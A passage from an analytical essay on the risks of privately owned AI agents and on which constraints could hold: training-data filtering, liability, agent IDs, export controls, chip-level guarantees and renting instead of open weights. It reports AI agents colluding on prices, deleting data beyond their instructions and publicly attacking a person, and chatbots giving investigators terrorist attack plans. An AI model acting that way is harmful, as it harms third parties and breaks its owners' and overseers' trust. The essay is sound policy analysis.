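- Miscoordination. The agents have the same goal, but their actions clash.
- Conflict. The agents have different goals and end up with a result that is worse than it needed to be, because another result would have been better for some of them and worse for none.
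- Collusion. The agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Two copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31, even though each car followed its own rules correctly. These are very old models, and Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI gets better at communicating. They warn that conflict and collusion could get worse as AI improves, because those problems come from the agents' incentives.

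For conflict, they cite an experiment called GovSim, by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (2024). In one version, five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and then they can talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-tonne limit, so the group can take 50 tonnes a month forever, or 10 tonnes each. One greedy agent is enough to empty the lake. If four agents take 10 tonnes a month and the fifth takes 20, the first month's catch leaves 40 tonnes, which grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the third month's catch empties the lake.

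Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on three similar problems involving fishing, shared pasture and pollution. Even with the best model, the resource survived in only about 54% of runs. Groups did better when the agents' instructions included a reminder to consider what would happen if everybody took as much as they did. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so today's may well do better. But cooperation was also easier in the experiment than it would be if everyone owned an agent, because there were only five agents and they could all talk to one another.

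A private agent could put similar pressure on everyday services. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can decide later and cancel the rest. One owner who did this would be a nuisance, but if everyone did, reservations would stop working. Code reviewers already face something like this. According to Cochran, OpenClaw's own maintainers receive so many AI-written contributions that they have had to change how they review them.

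Experiments with markets suggest that agents can collude without anyone telling them to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices for competing products. The programs could see past prices but could not send each other messages. They learned to keep prices high and to answer a price cut with a temporary price war. Two sellers typically captured 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. The share was lower with three or four sellers, which is mildly encouraging for a world with many owners.

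Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that GPT-4 agents told to seek long-run profit soon charged more than competitive prices, and that small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how much more. An owner could therefore take part in price fixing without knowing it.

Nobody has run a realistic experiment with millions of separately owned agents. The nearest thing is Moltbook, a social network meant for agents. But an early study from Tsinghua University, which Shambaugh cites in The Shamblog, estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity there.

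The US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows how quickly programs can amplify each other's actions. An investment fund used an automated program to sell futures worth about $4.1 billion, and high-speed trading programs began passing the contracts back and forth. According to the official report, they traded over 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. At the worst moment, the Dow Jones share index was down about 9% on the day. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds. This safeguard was a strong constraint because no trader could switch it off, but it was built into the exchange rather than the trading programs.

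### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without any accident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the American economy, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of output goes to labour. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

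If AI did the work that people do now, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters. Companies that gained from automation could use their wealth to shift laws and public opinion in favour of more of it. Kulveit and colleagues think people might notice this and still be unable to stop it, because anyone who resisted would lose to competitors who didn't.

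Small differences in growth would be enough to shrink the share of business that people oversee. Suppose two equally large companies use the same AI, but one has a person check every important decision. The careful company grows by 5% a year and the other by 10%. After 20 years, the careful company has 28% of their combined business, and after 50 years it has 9%. Its owners may feel that things are going well because it has grown the whole time. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of share relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many of them can't afford basic necessities.

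Universal ownership might offset some of the income people lose to AI, since workers replaced by an AI they owned would receive its earnings. But a model on a home computer would compete with thousands of copies in data centres, so most of the earnings would probably go to whoever owned the most computing power. Owning an AI also doesn't keep a person in charge of it. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun told it to answer people without asking first, though no competitor was forcing the operator to give up that control.

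There is much less evidence for gradual disempowerment than for accidents. Nobody has observed the whole process, and people have adapted to earlier waves of automation by moving to other work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI could eventually do nearly all mental work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technology will advance steadily while people slowly lose influence. A financial crash, a war or a political revolt could break that pattern. Unemployed people can still vote, at least at first, and would have a strong motive to tax AI or limit its use.

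The prediction that anyone who resists will lose also depends on the rules. Competition didn't force every factory to keep employing children, because laws against child labor applied to all the factories in a country. The same solution is harder between countries, since a state that limited AI could fall behind one that didn't.

### What better intent alignment would fix

Better intent alignment would prevent most cases in which an agent exceeds its instructions. Yue's agent would have asked before deleting anything, and the agent at PocketOS would have checked what it was about to delete. But if Andrew hadn't cared about strangers, an agent perfectly aligned with him might also have removed the person at the top of his waiting list. Outsiders need other protection, such as a booking system that checks permissions or a law that makes owners pay for the harm their agents cause.

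Alignment would do much less about conflict between agents. In the fishing example, each agent can serve its owner perfectly and the lake still runs out of fish. Alignment might help a little, because owners who trusted their agents could let them negotiate agreements and monitor whether others kept to them. But the same skills would make collusion easier.

Researchers disagree about whether alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. In the LessWrong discussion of their paper, Ryan Greenblatt doubted that people would lose control in this way if they could align individual AI systems at little extra cost. An aligned AI could warn its owner about where things were heading and manage the owner's money as well as any rival could. This resembles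 Christiano's strategy-stealing argument, and it works best for people who already own assets.

A warning helps only if the owner can act on it. The careful company in the example above could know what was happening and still have to choose between dropping its checks and shrinking relative to its rival.

Better alignment could even speed up the loss of control, because owners have less reason to check reliable agents. Suppose companies that check every AI decision grow 5% a year, and companies that don't grow 10% unless their AI ruins them. If unchecked AI ruins more than about 4.5% of the companies that rely on it each year, the careful companies grow faster on average, since 1.10 × (1 − 0.045) is about 1.05. If better alignment reduced that share to 1%, the careful companies would grow more slowly.

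## Which constraints on privately owned AI can hold

An AI perfectly aligned with its owner would still help an owner who wants to do harm, so some limits have to work against the owner's wishes. In general, the harder such a limit is to escape, the more power it gives to whoever enforces it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Any safeguard on a downloadable model must be built into the file, and people remove such safeguards. In autumn 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

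Leaving knowledge out of the training data should last longer, because a model that never learned something has nothing to unlock. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the main test of this, removed text that might help somebody make a biological weapon, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 3,000 books' worth of relevant text (300 million tokens). That was over ten times better than safeguards added after training, and the filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

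In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, also describes a tenfold improvement. But he says current techniques resist only a few dozen steps, or a couple of hundred at best, so the improvement started from a low base.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, whether through a search tool or by an owner who has the right scientific papers. The models were also tiny by the standards of late 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters, and a model that size may be able to infer some of the removed information from related subjects it did learn.

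Filtering takes little freedom from owners, since nobody has to watch them. It mainly hurts legitimate virologists, who would need to get a model with the missing knowledge elsewhere.

Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out, because a programmer who repairs a flaw needs much the same knowledge as an attacker who exploits it. Chinese developers still tried to limit their models' hacking abilities in autumn 2026, after their government proposed banning exports of AI attack tools. Ding and Anderson, writing in Business Standard, report that Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did something similar with K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, thinks removing such material from training is worth the effort but says no method can eliminate the risk.

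It isn't clear how much hacking ability these changes removed. Early results suggest that K3.1 Pro may still be better at building exploits than GLM-5.3. If models improve quickly enough, a developer can hold back part of a new model's hacking ability and still release a model more dangerous than the last one.

### Liability, licences and identification

Liability gives owners much less reason to be careful if they couldn't pay for the damage. Suppose an owner with $50,000 runs an agent that has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, but the owner's expected loss is only $500. Financially, it wouldn't be worth it for the owner to spend $600 to remove the risk.

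Compulsory insurance solves much of this problem for cars. It could do the same for AI agents, but insurers would need accident rates to set premiums, and nobody has reliable rates for personal agents.

Developers could also be liable for harm their models cause. The European Union's revised product liability law treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives a model away to attract paying customers might have to compensate victims, while a volunteer who republishes the model without its safeguards probably would not. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

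Licensing AI owners would be much harder than licensing drivers, because police can see a car on the road but can't tell a model from any other file without opening it. To find unlicensed copies, the state would have to search private computers, which is close to the surveillance of people that Bostrom describes. Licensing the companies that rent out large computers is more practical, because there are fewer of them and they already know who pays them.

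Agent identification relies on the services an agent uses to check its ID. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to useful information, such as whom to contact if it malfunctions. A bank or a booking site could turn away agents without one, and would not need to know how many other agents existed or where they were. IDs might have helped Scott Shambaugh find out who ran the agent that publicly attacked him.

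But identification does little against hacking, because an intruder doesn't ask for admission. An agent could also pretend to be a person, and services would then have to ask human users to prove they are human. Researchers have designed credentials that prove this without revealing who the person is. If services asked for passports instead, much of the internet would be difficult to use anonymously.

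### Export controls

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The order could stop foreign use of these models because customers only rented them, but it could not have switched off a model that people had already downloaded. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

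An earlier American rule, announced in January 2025, covered advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models (FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*). It left out weights that anyone could download, and the government withdrew it that May. Controlling the export of published weights would in practice mean restricting their publication, because a file that anyone can download soon reaches other countries. Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would end open access. Export controls also do little about domestic misuse.

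China's draft rules matter more for private ownership because Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. Exports of 14 would be banned outright and the other 26 would need a licence, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 concern AI. The proposed bans cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

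The draft would require companies to get a licence to export a large model's weights and certain trade secrets. As ChinaTalk reads it, a model is covered if it passes any one of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ calculations in training | None known; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ | Understates models that use only part of their network at a time |
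| 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 | Developers can design a model to stay just below |
| Among the world's ten best | Depends on the ranking | Rankings disagree, and the draft doesn't name one |

The Straits Times describes a narrower rule that would cover such models only if developers trained them on data that China considers important to national security or social stability.

The draft is less strict on open models than the thresholds suggest. It exempts technology that is already public. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says that open-source projects could get automatic licences, which would let a company export as soon as it registered the export. People abroad could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, as Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls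 could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 4 November, eleven days before the public consultation closed. The size threshold evidently didn't deter the company, but the proposed ban on attack tools may have had more influence, since Moonshot had reduced the model's hacking ability.

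If the rules become law, Chinese officials will have a large say in which models people in other countries can own. The commerce ministry cites safety, but ChinaTalk classifies the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property. Rules with that purpose could let a dangerous model through if it contained no valuable secrets.

### Limits in the chips

Advanced chips are harder to copy than files. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie discuss chips with a second processor in a sealed case. This "guarantee processor" could prove to outsiders what the chip had been computing and block computations that broke agreed rules. The device would disable itself if anyone tampered with it. An international body would oversee the factories and keep a register of chips and data centres. The full scheme is still a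 proposal.

Rival states would need to trust the same chip. One solution is for each of two blocs to make a guarantee processor, and for the device to lock if the two processors' outputs differ. Neither bloc could then use a secret back door alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the second processor might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%.

Under one proposal, inspectors would take apart about one finished device in every 1,000. If an attacker slipped 1,000 doctored chips into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). For a single doctored chip, the chance is only 0.1%. Inspections are therefore more likely to detect secret training of a powerful model, which would take a great many chips, than the copying of a finished model out of the system, for which one compromised device might be enough. If the developer has published the weights,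 copying the model doesn't require a compromised device at all.

Chip guarantees could help states agree on what anyone may train, but they would do much less about models people already have. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, and they expect malicious actors to obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power. They accept this because they mainly want to govern the most powerful models.

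Small amounts of computing power are becoming more useful. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined benchmark results for over 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. It also estimates that ten old data-centre processors, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be more than enough for a criminal to carry out phishing, voice-cloning fraud, sexual extortion or a propaganda campaign.

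Lowering the legal threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Puri found that ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or transcribing customer calls takes more computing than any of the criminal campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the fraudsters would block hospitals and call centres before it affected them.

Puri studied harms that societies can survive. Limits on chips would last longer against dangers that need the best models. K3.1 Pro takes up about 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed, roughly 44 times the 32 or so gigabytes that a high-end consumer graphics card has. If equally capable models shrank tenfold every year, they would fit on such a card after about 1.6 years. The delay could be longer because, as Puri acknowledges, small models often do better on benchmarks than in real use. It could also be shorter, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models for consumer cards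 were a year or less behind the best.

Guarantees built into chips could also become a tool of control, because whoever could change the rules could decide what everyone's computers were allowed to do. Aarne and Petrie discuss requiring several parties to approve any change, with a basic set of rules serving as a bill of rights. The danger to freedom would then depend mostly on how independent those parties were.

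### Renting instead of owning

The strongest constraint on ownership is to stop publishing the weights of capable models and let people rent them under supervision. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known case for this kind of policy in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want states to compete over AI and deter one another, but cooperate to keep dangerous capabilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. They argue that even rival governments share an interest in this, as they do in keeping nuclear weapons from such actors.

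Their plan has three parts, each modelled on controls over weapons of mass destruction:

- Compute security. Governments keep track of where advanced chips are and stop smuggling, perhaps with chips that report their location.
- Information security. Developers protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft.
- AI security. Companies detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as DNA suppliers refuse orders for known pathogens.

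The second and third parts assume that the developer wants to keep control of the model. If the developer releases the weights, protecting them from theft is pointless, and the company can't refuse users' requests because it never sees them. Nonproliferation therefore requires developers to keep dangerous models closed, which would rule out universal ownership of the most capable systems.

Supervision gives a company several chances to stop misuse. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper says that a developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, train it to resist tricks, monitor requests and answers, and watch for users who keep returning to dangerous subjects. Training a model to resist tricks usually takes over a million hours of processor time by itself. Casper considers these measures quite strong together, though not perfect,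 if a company uses the best version of each.

Many companies' safeguards are still weak. The US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the power grid. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, which describes the test, also draws on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian terrorist group Boko Haram. They said the group had used leading AI systems to make its bombs deadlier and to learn from failed attacks.

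These failures contradict Casper less directly than they seem to. He says that companies' safety evaluations concentrate on biology, chemistry and hacking, so the companies may guard less carefully against help with bombs. Also, many questions that help a terrorist group sound innocent. According to the article, for example, Boko Haram fighters learned from AI how to jump trenches on motorcycles. A company that blocked every such question would lose most of its customers.

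This policy restricts freedom more than any other constraint here. A provider can read everything its customers ask, and the June shutdown showed that one government can cut off a model worldwide with a single letter. Somebody who fears concentrated power more than terrorism could reasonably reject the policy even if it worked.

A compromise would be to restrict only the abilities that help attackers most. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends delaying and limiting broad access to these abilities while making society more resilient. People could then own a general assistant and rent a specialized virology AI after an identity check. This looks feasible for biology if owners can't easily train the missing knowledge back into filtered models. It would be much harder for hacking because hacking is so close to ordinary programming.

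### What forecasters think constraints would achieve

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters how AI might affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The table shows the median expert's estimates from *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The last column assumes that the yearly risk stays the same for a century.

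| Situation | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new AI ability | 0.3% | 26% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on laboratory problems | 1.5% | 78% |
| The same AI, with safeguards on closed models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% | 33% |

On these estimates, the constraints would remove over 90% of the extra risk from AI. But the 0.4% estimate assumes both measures, so it doesn't show how much keeping models closed would further reduce the risk if every DNA supplier already screened its orders. That question matters more for private ownership, because DNA screening places no restrictions on AI owners.

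The estimates are informed opinion, and experts have erred in both directions. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but one of OpenAI's models had done so in a test in April 2025. In the laboratory trial described earlier, experts predicted that 27% of novices with AI would succeed, and 5% did. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would also be thousands of times smaller than Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

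In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published a second forecast, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, which ends with nine falsifiable predictions. The paper defines a major attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the first will probably involve an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He saw a credible risk of such an attack within months or a year or two, "if not now", and expected open models to match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 by around Christmas.

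If the first major attack involved help from a well-guarded rented model rather than a privately owned one, that would weaken the case for renting. But it may be hard to tell whether AI made the difference. An attacker driving a lorry killed 86 people in Nice without AI, and in 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage, according to the White House. So an attacker who used a chatbot for part of the planning might have succeeded without it.

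*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effects on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. This fits Cronin's finding that attackers seldom use the newest technology. The forecast is less reassuring about the rare group that wants to cause a plague.

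### If one major developer declines

Building safeguards into a model, or renting out access instead of releasing the weights, protects the public only if every developer of sufficiently dangerous models does it. Suppose ten companies reach a dangerous capability and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back the weights. The chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Companies also have more incentive to publish as others stop, because the last one to offer an open model would have no competition for users who want one.

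Restraint by other developers can still gain time. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 84 days further behind the closed models in early December 2026 than the Chinese K3.1 Pro. If no Chinese company had published its weights, people would have waited about twelve weeks longer to own a model of a given ability, which is about as long as the PHP audit and repair took. If only Amazon had withheld its weights, the wait would not have changed.

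This supports part of Just Security's argument that shutting down American open-weight development would push users towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress. Joint action by the two countries could still work. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that both governments signalled plans to restrict open-weight models in July 2026. The American government wanted partly to protect investment in its own companies' models, so the two countries might restrict the same technology for different reasons. Developers elsewhere could still publish open-weight models, probably after a longer delay.

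Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that governments drop export controls that don't work and pay more attention to the firms that provide access to models, which are often better placed to act. For now, this could work even against a developer that refuses to cooperate. Few organisations have the hardware to run the largest open models, so most people who want to use one need a host. If the main hosts refused to run a model without safeguards, most individuals would be unable to use it even if its developer published the weights. That barrier would weaken as models of the same ability became small enough to run at home, and it would not stop a criminal group rich enough to buy its own machines.

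Constraints outside the AI don't depend on its developer. A DNA supplier can refuse an order no matter which model helped write it, and a bank can turn away an unidentified agent without knowing who trained it. Some companies don't apply these constraints, such as DNA suppliers that don't screen orders, but a government can find a company that sells DNA far more easily than it can find a copied model file.
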